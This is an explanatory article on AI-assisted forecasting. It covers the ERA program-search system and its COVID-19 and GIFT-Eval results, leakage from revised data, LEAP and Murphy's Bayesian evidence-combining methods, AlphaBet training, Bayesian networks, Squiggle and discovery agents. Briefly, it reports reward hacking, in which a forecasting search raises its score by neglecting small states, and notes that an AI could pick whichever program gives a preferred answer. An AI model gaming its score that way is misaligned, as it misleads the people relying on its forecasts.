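1. A language model reads a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a Python program.
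2. ERA runs the program on past data and scores it.
3. ERA picks one of the programs written so far and shows the language model its code and score.
4. The language model writes a new version, and ERA goes back to step 2.

PySR searches in a similar way, but it alters formulas at random. ERA's language model can choose a change to fix a specific problem, such as adding a holiday adjustment when the errors are large in December.

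The choice in step 3 is a *tree search*, so called because each program branches off from the one it revised. If ERA always picked the best program, it could get stuck revising one that had no improvements left in it. So it gives every program a priority:

priority = rank + √N / (n × (1 + v))

Rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs so far. For each program, v counts the program itself and all its descendants, and N is the total of these counts. Suppose ERA has written seven programs and N is 17. The best program has four descendants, so its priority is 1 + √17 / (7 × 6) ≈ 1.10. The second best has a rank of 0.83 and no descendants, so its priority is 0.83 + √17 / (7 × 2) ≈ 1.13. ERA therefore works on the second-best program next.

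To test whether the search was worthwhile, Aygün and colleagues also asked language models for 1,000 separate programs and kept the best. On a flu forecasting task, the best of 1,000 programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro had a weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 92.4, while a search of only 128 programs reached 72.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 85.0 and 84.6, a difference within the normal variation between runs. All these scores come from the data used to choose the programs, so they probably overstate the programs' accuracy somewhat.

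### The COVID-19 test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, dozens of teams send it forecasts of hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, for the current week and each of the next three. A forecast consists of 23 quantiles, such as the number that admissions should exceed only 10% of the time. The hub takes the median of the teams' figures for each quantile, and the resulting *ensemble* has usually been more accurate than any one team.

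Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the 2024–25 season after most of it was over. ERA used past admissions and each jurisdiction's population. For every forecasting period, the researchers ran a new search of 2,000 programs, scored them on the preceding six weeks, and used the best one to forecast the next two weeks. Over the season, these programs had an average WIS of 25.9, 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

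So ERA's entry in this comparison was a series of programs, and at two weeks per program, the season would have needed about 14. Each program was reusable across places, since the same code produced forecasts for Texas and Vermont, but the test didn't show whether a program written in November would still work in February. Gooen expects AI to write models when people need them, which is roughly what ERA did.

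The August survey warns that a search that repeatedly uses the same test data can select programs that merely suit those data. Suppose all 2,000 programs had a true average WIS of 30, and luck over six weeks typically raised or lowered a score by 2. If their luck were independent, the winner would score about 23 on those weeks, then average about 30 on later weeks. ERA's programs are related, so the effect would be smaller. Aygün's team avoided counting this luck as skill by scoring each winner on later weeks.

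In a separate experiment, the researchers gave ERA short descriptions of eight models that other teams had submitted. ERA's versions beat six of the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used. ERA also combined pairs of these models, and 11 of the 26 combinations beat both of the models they were made from.

In this experiment, 14 of ERA's programs beat the CDC ensemble, but the comparison covered only three weeks in April 2025. With 52 places and four horizons, that makes 624 forecasts, many of which would have been right or wrong together.

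### Corrected figures gave ERA an advantage

Some hospitals report late, and CDC revises its figures as their reports arrive. The teams that submitted forecasts during the season had to use the first figures. ERA used the figures as they stood on May 1, 2025, after most of the revisions.

This can make a large difference even if two forecasters use the same formula. In the hospital example, admissions rose from 710 to 780. Suppose some hospitals had missed the deadline, so that the first report for the second week was 700. The growth formula would then have predicted about 660 weekly admissions four weeks later. With the corrected figure of 780, it predicts about 1,140.

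In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) checked how much this had helped ERA. They sorted the forecasts by how far CDC later revised the last figure available to the live teams.

| Later revision of the last figure | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
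| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the revisions were at most 1%, but ERA appeared to be 31% better where they exceeded 25%. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of ERA's total lead.

Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of the improvement. ERA's forecasts in the middle rows also used corrected figures, which may explain its small lead there. When they sorted state-weeks by the size of the revision in admissions instead of as a percentage, the ratio was 0.98 for the 61% with revisions of ten admissions or fewer. They still think it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

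Aygün and colleagues had said they ignored differences between the first and final figures, but also argued that ERA's lead came from better prediction. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a forecaster at the University of Virginia, had already urged caution about the result. It said that models that did well on past data had often failed in live use, partly because agencies fill in and correct their reports later.

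This problem was in the data that the researchers gave ERA's programs, so nobody could have found it by reading the programs themselves. Bracher and Funk noticed clues in the published results. For example, the forecasts for December 28, when holidays delay reporting, accounted for 28% of ERA's lead. To test their suspicion, they needed ERA's individual forecasts, which Aygün's team sent them on request and has since put online. An outsider who wants to audit a forecasting program therefore needs its code, its past forecasts and the data available on each date.

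### The live trial

The surest way to avoid this problem is to submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, did so during the 2025–26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. Their system wrote varied programs for each disease and combined the forecasts. The combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. The system also worked for RSV, despite having little past data on it.

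This is much better evidence than the retrospective test. In April, Google Research (2026) reported that its forecasts had been at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. After the trial, Bracher and Funk described the system as top for all three diseases. They see no conflict with their own findings, because Google had changed its method and because models' relative performance varies a lot from season to season.

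Nicholas Reich, who runs the two public leaderboards, is a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the trial. His involvement matters less because outsiders can download the submissions from the hubs and recalculate the scores. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google relied on its own analysis. Google's forecasts may also have influenced the ensemble they were compared with, because CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's flu model among the contributors to its forecasts.

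Earlier live results were less impressive. NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, part of a training course, scores the COVID-19 forecasts that teams submitted up to July 2025. It uses a relative weighted interval score, which compares models on the forecasts they have in common. A score of 1 is average, and lower is better. A Google ensemble scored 1.07, against 0.74 for the CDC ensemble. But Google submitted forecasts in only 12 of the 33 weeks, and NFIDD warns that missing forecasts make such rankings unreliable. The later trial may also have used a quite different set of programs.

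Martinson and colleagues found that having the search minimize errors on a logarithmic scale prevented *reward hacking*, in which a system improves its score without doing the task better. On the ordinary scale, an error of 100 admissions counts ten times as much as an error of 10, so a search could score well by improving its forecasts for California and Texas and neglecting Vermont. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 1,100 admissions when there were 1,000 counts the same as predicting 110 when there were 100.

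### Why an ensemble is harder to read

For the live trial, Google replaced the best single program with an ensemble. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* supports this choice. It reports that no type of model consistently beat the others over the seasons it reviewed, and that ensembles generally did better.

Ensembles work because some of their members' errors cancel out. If n programs have equally large errors and the correlation between any two programs' errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

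√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With ten programs and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.53, so the typical error falls by almost half, compared with only 9% when the correlation is 0.8. Programs written by the same language model may well make similar mistakes, so it helps to have the model follow different methods.

But an ensemble is harder to understand than any of its members. Suppose the health department uses three programs to forecast flu admissions four weeks from now. One assumes 10% weekly growth and predicts 1,142, one follows a straight line and predicts 1,020, and one predicts 950, the average for that week in past years. The ensemble takes the median, 1,020.

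If an epidemiologist raises the growth rate to 15%, the first program's forecast rises to about 1,360, but the median stays at 1,020. If they lower it to 5%, the first program predicts 948 and the median falls to 950, the historical average. The median seems to respond suddenly when the growth rate is lowered but not at all when it is raised, and the epidemiologist has to look at all three programs to see why.

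Tracing how each input affects the forecast is manageable with three programs. With dozens, it would take far more work, because a different program might supply each of the 23 quantiles, and those programs might change every week. An outsider with all the code and data could still reproduce the forecast exactly. Much the same is true of the CDC ensemble, which combines models from many separate teams.

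### One program for many kinds of data

Aygün and colleagues had ERA write a general forecasting program as well as the ones for COVID-19. They tested the general program on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks made from different versions of 28 datasets. The datasets come from seven fields, with measurements taken anywhere from every second to once a year.

In the first experiment, ERA wrote a separate program for each of 92 of the 97 tasks. The other five were too large, so the researchers used a simple baseline for them. ERA could use standard machine-learning libraries. Together, its programs beat every entry on the May 18, 2025 leaderboard, including large neural networks trained for forecasting.

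The second experiment is more relevant to reusability. ERA had to write a single program for all 97 tasks using only basic libraries for arithmetic, tables and holiday dates. The result makes a forecast by adding up separate parts:

forecast = level + trend + seasonal effect + date and holiday effects + correction for recent errors

The parts of a forecast for flu admissions in the week after next might be 700 + 60 + 40 − 30 + 10 = 780, where the −30 is for a holiday. The program first estimates the level, subtracts it from the data, looks for a trend in what remains, and so on for each part. It also flattens the trend gradually, so that a few weeks of growth don't lead to an absurd forecast for next year.

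A user who disagrees with the forecast can see which part of the program is responsible. The program adjusts for public holidays in only six countries: the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia. A Brazilian hospital could discover this by reading the code and add Brazil's holidays. A similar gap in a neural network would be much harder to notice or correct.

To use the program on new data, people try its eight preset configurations on part of the data and keep the one that does best, without needing a new search or a language model. The program is probably the clearest example so far of an AI producing a forecasting model that is explicit, auditable and reusable.

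The program was also fairly accurate. GIFT-Eval compares each error with that of a *seasonal naive* forecast, which for weekly flu admissions would repeat the figure from the same week last year. A score of 1 means no improvement on this forecast. ERA's first general program scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.77 after the researchers let it use more configurations and suggested the holiday library, and to 0.734 after a last round of searching. The final average error was about 27% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. Aygün and colleagues call this result highly competitive with the May 2025 leaderboard.

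That leaderboard is now out of date. GIFT-Eval's organizers corrected the data and scoring in July 2025, and in August they changed the rules because some large forecasting models had seen test data during training. Aygün and colleagues chose not to enter the revised competition. They also scored only single-number forecasts, so their results don't show whether the program can estimate how uncertain its forecasts are.

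### Programs that describe how an epidemic spreads

A program that adds up trends and seasonal effects can't say what would happen if schools closed. For that, the health department needs a *mechanistic* program, which represents the process that produces the data. The epidemic equation is one example. Another is the renewal equation:

new infections this week = R × (w₁ × infections last week + w₂ × infections two weeks ago + …)

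R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and the weights w, which add up to 1, describe how long transmission takes. Closing schools would reduce R, so the department can represent a closure in the equation by lowering R, though it still has to estimate by how much.

ERA can write programs like this. One of its successful hybrids combined a renewal equation with a statistical model that responds quickly to recent trends. But mechanistic programs don't necessarily make the best short-term forecasts. In NFIDD's comparison of teams that submitted regularly in 2024–25, a renewal-equation model had a relative WIS of 0.89, somewhat better than the hub's simple baseline at 0.97. A detailed simulation of how people travel and infect one another did worse than both, at 1.20.

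Searching for programs by forecasting score may do little to favor the right mechanism. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) tested a system that searches for the structure of a flu model and its constants together. A language model generates candidate programs, and the system fits each one to past data on the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. To test a program on a new season, the researchers kept its main constants fixed, estimated only the starting conditions from the weeks observed so far, and ran it one to four weeks ahead.

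On real flu data, the search returned the baseline model. The paper considers this the correct result because the data contained too little information about longer-term behavior to show which structure was right. In another test on battery data, the data did distinguish between structures, and the mechanism the search found held up under more careful scoring.

A health department that scored programs only on four-week forecasts would have the same problem. The straight line and the leveling-off curve fitted to flu admissions earlier, for example, agree at four weeks and diverge only later. The department could easily choose a program that forecasts well but poorly estimates the effect of closing schools.

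*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* also found that the search could go wrong if it evaluated programs before fitting their constants properly. PySR's numerical optimizer helps prevent this mistake.

Supplying some of the structure in advance can help. Google Research describes an experiment in which researchers gave ERA the wiring diagram of a simulated zebrafish, but not the rules governing the connections, and had it work out how the fish responds to moving stripes. ERA found circuits that also predicted the response to new stimuli, and the researchers could check the circuits because they knew how the simulation worked. Epidemiologists can't check a program against a known mechanism in this way, but they could require it to include established facts about immunity or the time between infections.

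Martinson and colleagues automated part of this with an AI judge that checks whether a program follows the scientific theory it is supposed to implement. This can stop the search from replacing an epidemic model with a trend line unnoticed, but passing the check doesn't show that the theory is right.

### Reading the published code

Google has published the best programs for each problem in the ERA paper. It has also published the full tree from one search per problem, with the changes between versions highlighted, so readers can see which change caused each jump in the score. The system behind these programs was not available in September 2025, which the University of Virginia commentary criticized, but Google has since released a version of it.

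People with relevant expertise can check what such programs do. On a genetics task, Aygün and colleagues asked ERA to write 30 programs, three for each of ten named methods. Experts read them all and found that two used a different method from the one requested. It is less clear whether reviewers would also spot subtler mistakes.

Forecasting programs vary greatly in how much there is to understand. The table compares one of the models ERA imitated with three kinds of program ERA wrote.

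| Program | How it makes a forecast | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week model for COVID-19 | Weighted sum of the last six weeks | Yes |
| General program for GIFT-Eval | Adds level, trend, season, holidays and a correction | Yes, with some patience |
| Boosted trees combined with seasonal averages | Adds many small decision trees to a historical average | Each tree, but hardly the total |
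| Neural network linking the states | Passes learned signals between neighboring states | No |

The six-week model came from a team at the University of Massachusetts, whose description of it takes only three short sentences. If A is weekly admissions, it is roughly

A(t)^¼ = φ₁ A(t−1)^¼ + … + φ₆ A(t−6)^¼ + noise

The weights φ are the same everywhere, but the amount of noise differs by state. Taking the fourth root stops the largest states from dominating. The model's formula fits on one line, yet in NFIDD's comparison of regular entrants it came second to the CDC ensemble, the product of a national collaboration. Its average WIS for individual states was about 13% higher than the ensemble's (lower is better).

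One of the 14 ERA programs that beat the ensemble in April 2025 was a neural network. Its Python code is public, but mostly describes how to build and train the network, which is still an opaque model. According to the University of Virginia commentary, some of ERA's strongest forecasting programs use deep learning and are harder to explain than its programs for genetics.

Code length is therefore a poor guide to how readable a program is. A few lines can call a standard library that builds hundreds of decision trees, while ERA's general program is easier to follow partly because its method had to be written out in the code. Anyone who wants readable programs from a system like ERA could restrict the libraries in the same way, or subtract points for complexity as PySR does, since ERA's score rewarded only accuracy.

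Restricting the libraries probably makes forecasts less accurate. On GIFT-Eval, the programs with full access to machine-learning libraries beat every entry on the leaderboard, while the restricted program was only competitive with them. But the unrestricted programs also had a separate search for almost every task, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from keeping the restricted program readable.

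## Explicit models for one-off political and economic questions

Symbolic regression and program synthesis both learn from many past cases. A question such as whether two particular governments will sign a trade treaty by the end of June may have no matching past cases. The two governments may never have negotiated a treaty before, and the most useful evidence might be a remark a minister made last week.

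A forecaster can write an explicit model for a one-off political or economic question, but most of its numbers have to come from judgment. A language model can supply these judgments, and a formula can combine them into a probability. Two 2026 studies compared this approach with letting the language model choose the probability itself and reached opposite results.

### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

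The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Suppose governments sign about 20% of comparable treaties by the planned date. The prior odds, before any evidence about this treaty, are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

A newspaper then reports that the negotiators have agreed on a text. The forecaster expects such a report in 60% of the cases where the governments sign in time and in 15% of the cases where they don't. The *likelihood ratio* is 60 / 15 = 4, so the report multiplies the odds by 4. Next, an opposition party threatens to block the treaty. The forecaster expects such a threat in 20% of the cases where the governments sign in time and in 40% of the others, a ratio of 0.5.

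final odds = 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5

Odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. A reader who thinks newspapers often announce agreements too early can raise the 15% to 30%, which lowers the forecast to 20%.

If a second newspaper repeats the first one's story and the forecaster treats it as new evidence, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the probability doubles to 67%. Counting a third newspaper the same way raises it to 89%, although the repeated stories add no new information.

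Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. A copied story isn't independent of the original. Once the first story is published, the copy is likely to appear whether or not the governments sign, so its ratio should be about 1. If the second newspaper had also spoken to a separate source, a ratio of 1.5 might be reasonable, which would give 43%. An AI that searches the web will find many copies of the same story, so it needs some way to recognize them.

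### LEAP: rating each piece of evidence alone

Most AI forecasters put all the evidence they have found into one prompt and ask for a probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a system that divides the work differently:

1. It sets a prior. For a share price or an economic index, the prior comes from recent figures. Otherwise the language model estimates one before it sees any evidence.
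2. The language model reads one piece of evidence at a time, without seeing the others or the forecast so far. It labels how strongly the evidence supports or opposes each possible answer, and names the original source.
3. Fixed code turns the labels into numbers. On questions where several answers can be correct, strong support usually means that the evidence would appear with a probability of 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, a ratio of about 5.7.
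4. The code keeps one item from each original source and combines the numbers with the prior, using a version of Bayes' rule.

The code can also repeat the calculation, leaving out one item of evidence at a time, to show how much each mattered. LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80% chance of winning the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship. Without the tournament's official page, that probability would have been 36 points lower. The same language model gave Portugal the highest probability, 33%, when it had all the evidence in one prompt.

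Chen and colleagues ran their detailed tests on 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every version in the table received the same evidence. Lower scores are better.

| Version | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt (baseline) | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Baseline with LEAP's prior added | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
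| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior accounts for a bit over a quarter of LEAP's improvement in Brier score, since the baseline also improves when given the same prior. LEAP uses about twice as much text per task as the baseline, but this doesn't explain the rest of the improvement, because averaging two baseline forecasts, both with the prior, still gave a Brier score of 0.250.

Without a prior, LEAP's headline score, which mostly measures how often the top answer is correct, fell from 0.728 for the full version to 0.643, slightly below the baseline's 0.651. The gap from the baseline is less than one task in 60 and could easily be chance, but the drop from the full version is much larger. Removing grouping mainly hurt calibration, as the treaty example would suggest, because counting copies as new evidence makes forecasts too confident.

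### Murphy's test of explicit updating

Murphy tested a similar idea and found that it made forecasts worse. His system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, is only loosely Bayesian, because the language model writes each new probability without a formula. Murphy replayed the same searches on 80 ForecastBench questions and updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule instead.

To get the likelihood ratios, he asked Gemini 3 Flash to assume that the answer was Yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be. He then asked again, assuming No. If the ratings are r₁ and r₀, then

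new odds = old odds × ((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))^α

An exponent α below 1 weakens the evidence, which helps correct for overlapping reports. Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 8.5 / 4.5 ≈ 1.89. With α at 0.35, the ratio shrinks to about 1.25, which raises a forecast of 20% to only 24%.

| Method | Brier Index (higher is better) | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone, ignoring all the searches | 63.1 | 0.136 |
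| Bayes' rule, rating each search's results alone | 63.1 | 0.136 |
| Best version of Bayes' rule | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Language model writes the new probability | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The best version used short summaries of the search results and let Gemini consider earlier evidence when it rated new evidence. Even so, it improved on the prior less than 40% as much as the language model did by updating the probability itself. In one weaker version, the best value of α was 0, which means that the forecasts were most accurate when they ignored the evidence.

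Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions, which favors Bayes' rule, so the real gap may be larger. But 80 questions is a small sample. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, an experiment needs about 155 independent forecasts to reliably detect a Brier difference of 0.03 if the two methods typically disagree by 15 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

LEAP was compared with a weaker baseline, which reads everything once and then answers, while Murphy's system revises its notes as it searches. Chen and colleagues' main results, from a larger set of 347 tasks, suggest that this difference matters a lot. The table gives Brier scores for five language models.

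| Language model | One prompt | LEAP | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 | 0.064 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 | 0.106 |

Models that did worse with a single prompt gained more from LEAP, and the two best models gained nothing by this measure. The detailed tests used GPT-5.4-mini, which had one of the largest gains. Chen and colleagues discuss Murphy's system but didn't test LEAP against it, so an agent that keeps good notes could outperform LEAP even where LEAP beats a single prompt.

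The choice of language models may also have favored the winning method in each study. Most of the models in the LEAP study are small and cheap, and they might be better at judging one article than at weighing twenty. In Murphy's study, Gemini 3 Flash rated the evidence used in Bayes' rule. If the winning forecasts came from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Murphy used for most of his agent experiments, the difference between models could explain part of the gap.

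The questions also differed, since only 157 of LEAP's 347 tasks are forecasts and the others ask for facts that a good search could find, such as the name of a cathedral. This difference probably isn't the main explanation, because in the detailed tests LEAP improved the Brier score about as much on the forecasts (from 0.284 to 0.214) as on the rest. But on ForecastBench's data-series questions, a news article may look equally typical whether a share price ends the month slightly up or slightly down.

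The studies also divided the evidence differently. LEAP rates single items and removes copies. Murphy's version rates everything from one search together, about 7,600 characters on average before summarizing, and the next search may return some of the same stories. Grouping items by source clearly helped LEAP, but LEAP beat its baseline even without grouping, so this difference can't be the whole explanation either.

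Dividing the evidence can also prevent a language model from connecting related facts, as one of Murphy's examples shows. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast stayed at 65% for several steps and then fell to 28% without any new search result. The language model had connected two earlier findings, that the site seemed to consist of old, fixed pages and that its maps were images somebody would have to redraw by hand. WorldAtlas didn't display the name in time. The other four runs didn't make this connection, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%. LEAP couldn't have made it either, since its language model never processes two pieces of evidence together.

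How the studies turned judgments into numbers seems at least as important. In Murphy's best version, α is 0.35. Even ratings of 10 and 0 then multiply the odds by only 21^0.35 ≈ 2.9, so a report that the two governments had signed the treaty would raise a 20% forecast to 42%. A higher α would fix this case but exaggerate all the weaker evidence. In LEAP's conversion table, by contrast, ordinary strong support multiplies an answer's odds by about 5.7 when several answers can be correct, but a rule-based check that confirms the answer can multiply them by about 200. When Chen and colleagues halved or doubled the strength of all the evidence, the Brier score stayed between 0.206 and 0.217, so LEAP's numbers were already about right on average.

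Murphy's prior, which was the market price where one existed and 0.5 elsewhere, may also have hurt accuracy. Traders read the news, so a market price already reflects much of what the agent finds. If traders had already moved the treaty's price to 33% because of the newspaper report and the opposition's threat, applying the same two ratios again would give 50% by counting the same evidence twice, as in the copied-story mistake. For questions without a market price, 0.5 can be a very poor starting point. According to Murphy's own figures, ForecastBench's questions about tenfold jumps in armed conflict almost never resolve Yes.

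These explanations could all be partly true. To separate them, researchers could test one strong language model on the same evidence in four setups: a single prompt, Murphy's notes, LEAP, and Murphy's ratings combined with LEAP's prior and grouping.

### Training on outcomes instead

AlphaBet, which Ye and colleagues introduced in October 2026, improves the language model's judgment through training. Its training used 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event as of at least three dates, using only news available by each date, and received a higher reward for a better Brier score.

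Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with an adaptation of Murphy's system that used the same language model, GLM-4.5-Air, without training. In that adaptation, as in Murphy's own system, the model updates its probabilities itself. Each score below is the sum of the squared errors for all possible answers, so it can range from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above.

| System | Brier score | 95% interval |
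|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air alone | 0.731 | 0.685–0.777 |
| With Murphy's method | 0.671 | 0.630–0.711 |
| With AlphaBet's training | 0.626 | 0.574–0.677 |

The last two intervals overlap, but AlphaBet also did better on a second benchmark, scoring 0.528 against 0.592. Neither system has a fixed formula like LEAP's for combining evidence, so the comparison is mainly between trained judgment and organized notes.

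A further experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from better probabilities, and much less from better research. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that each version had found and asked different models to forecast from them. Using the untrained model's articles, the trained model scored 0.642 and the untrained model scored 0.702. Switching to the articles that AlphaBet had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

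This is awkward for anyone who wants explicit models, because LEAP writes down how evidence becomes a probability, while AlphaBet improves that same step inside an opaque model. Asking the trained model to keep written notes between dates barely hurt its performance (it scored 0.630), but a reader can't calculate the probability from those notes or from other prose reasons.

Neither study combined training with an explicit formula, but a developer could keep LEAP's formula and train the language model to rate evidence better by rewarding it for the accuracy of the final forecast. Although the ratings would still come from an opaque model, anyone could see them and check the arithmetic.

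### Bayesian networks

Bayes' rule treats the treaty's outcome as a single unknown and updates its probability using evidence. A *Bayesian network* also describes what the outcome depends on. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables whose arrows point to it.

Suppose signing the treaty depends on whether the negotiators agree on a text (60% likely) and whether the government keeps its majority in parliament (70% likely).

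| Text agreed? | Majority kept? | Chance of signing by June |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Either | 2% |

If the two conditions are independent, the chance of signing is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

The forecast falls to about 7% if the government loses its majority and rises to 45% if the negotiators agree on a text. A modeler can also account for copied stories by adding a variable for the original leak and drawing arrows from it to both newspapers. A second report of the leak then barely changes the forecast.

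Someone has to supply all the numbers, which is difficult because the tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a table with 1,024 rows. Language models can fill in tables this large, but their figures may be wrong.

Several systems use language models to help build explicit probabilistic models. Chen and colleagues describe BIRD, which has a language model list the factors that matter for a question and roughly estimate their probabilities, then builds a Bayesian model from the answers. Nafar and colleagues start with existing Bayesian networks for a whole subject and have a language model estimate the probabilities, which is most useful where data are scarce. Murphy describes BayesAgent, in which the language model works out the variables and connections for each new question and standard algorithms do the calculation.

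Having software do the arithmetic seems to matter. Murphy cites a 2025 experiment with 38 prompts in which telling language models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts worse. Those models were much weaker than today's and had to do the updating in prose.

### Squiggle programs

Many economic questions are about quantities, which a short program can model more naturally than a network. Gooen's institute developed Squiggle, a programming language for such estimates, whose inputs can be ranges as well as single numbers. The institute also built Squiggle AI, which uses language models to write the programs.

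Suppose a government plans a 10% tariff, and the question is whether it will raise more than $4 billion in its first year. A program could calculate

revenue = imports × share of imports that continue × tariff rate

The forecaster thinks imports would be $40–60 billion without the tariff and that 60–90% of those imports would continue under it, and is 90% sure of each range. If both quantities follow lognormal distributions and are independent, the median revenue is $3.6 billion, with a 90% range of about $2.7–4.8 billion. The chance that revenue exceeds $4 billion is 27%.

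A user can change any of these inputs, but raising the tariff rate to 15% gives a misleading answer. The program then gives a 96% chance, but it still assumes that 60–90% of imports would continue, although a higher tariff would presumably discourage more of them. To be reusable for other tariffs, the program has to calculate that share from the rate. It could then serve as one of Gooen's scorable functions and make forecasts for many countries and tariffs.

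It isn't clear that such programs make forecasts more accurate. Language models often give surprisingly good estimates without writing any code, so a useful test would compare their forecasts with and without a program on the same questions. No published benchmark appears to have done this for Squiggle. A program can also look more objective than it is, because an AI or its user can generate several and keep the one that gives the answer they prefer.

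### Auditing and reusing a judgment-based model

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how much of a forecast an outsider can check. The task was to forecast the highest price that Apple shares would reach on January 23, 2026. LEAP used the seven most recent daily highs to set a prior with a mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. It threw out an analyst's target of $190 because that figure was more than four standard deviations from the mean. Of the 17 remaining items, only the previous day's high and a recent opening price had much weight. The final forecast was $250.16, with a standard deviation of $5.70.

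The published figures also reveal a likely mistake that a reader could not have found in a single number or a page of prose. The previous day's high should already have been among the seven highs behind the prior, so LEAP seems to have counted it twice. Its grouping step checks for duplicates among the pieces of evidence but doesn't compare them with the prior. Leaving out the duplicate would move the forecast by only about 15 cents but raise the standard deviation to about $6.40, so LEAP was somewhat overconfident.

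LEAP's explicit forecast was no more accurate than the baseline in this case. The actual high was $249.41. The baseline had predicted $249.00, with an 80% range of $245.50–253.50, while LEAP's range was about $242.80–257.50.

LEAP's output is therefore auditable, at least down to the language model's ratings, but it applies to only one question. The weights for Apple's share price in January can't be used for February, and the evidence on one treaty doesn't apply to the next. The code works for any question, but only if a language model rates the new evidence first. Anyone with the trained AlphaBet model can use it on a new question but can't trace how it reaches its answer. A network for a whole subject or a well-designed Squiggle program comes closer to being both auditable and reusable. For example, a network for trade treaties could keep its structure while users changed the chance that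 a particular government would keep its majority.

The likelihood ratios might be the most valuable part to save. Suppose an AI found 200 past treaty negotiations in news archives, 40 of which ended with a signature on time. If newspapers had reported an agreed text in 24 of those 40 and in 24 of the other 160, the 60% and 15% in the first example would be measurements, and forecasters could reuse the ratio of 4 for any similar treaty. The AI would have to decide which negotiations and reports were comparable, preferably without knowing how each case ended. The same data would show how often negotiators finish on time, replacing the guess behind the prior.

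## AI-assisted discovery and whether its models can be reused

A likelihood ratio measured on 200 past treaties stays accurate only while negotiators and newspapers behave as they used to. If negotiators start announcing agreed texts early to pressure their parliaments, an announcement becomes weaker evidence, and a forecaster who keeps the old ratio will be overconfident. A model of why governments sign treaties might still hold after the change. Scientists usually use "discovery" to mean finding a model of that kind, and AI agents have begun to attempt it.

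### Two formulas that agree until schools close

Suppose a health department has flu data from winter term weeks, when admissions grew by 10% a week, and from the summer holidays, when they shrank by 10% a week. Two formulas for the weekly growth factor g fit these data equally well:

g = 0.9 + 0.2 × cold

g = 0.9 + 0.2 × school

Here "cold" is 1 in cold weeks and 0 in warm ones, and "school" is 1 when schools are open and 0 when they are closed. The two variables have always had the same value in the data, so both formulas get the same score on any accuracy measure. But if the department closes schools in January, when weekly admissions are 780, the weather formula predicts 1,142 admissions four weeks later and the school formula predicts 512.

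Curve fitting can't distinguish between the formulas with these data. A discovery agent, an AI system that gathers its own evidence, would look for a case where their predictions differ. September is one, because schools are open while the weather is still warm. Christmas is another, although late hospital reports make its figures unreliable. If September admissions are flat, both formulas are wrong and the agent has to revise them, perhaps to g = 0.9 + 0.1 × cold + 0.1 × school. This version predicts that admissions will stay at 780 with schools closed in January.

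Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, automates this cycle. The agent keeps a pool of candidate models and gives each one a weight. In the simpler version of the method,

weight ∝ P(data | model with its best constants) / n^(k/2)

where n is the number of observations and k the number of adjustable constants. With 25 observations, a model with one extra constant has to make the data five times as probable to earn the same weight. The agent then runs the experiment on which the candidates' predictions differ most. It uses a language model only to propose new candidates, mainly when even the best one fits badly.

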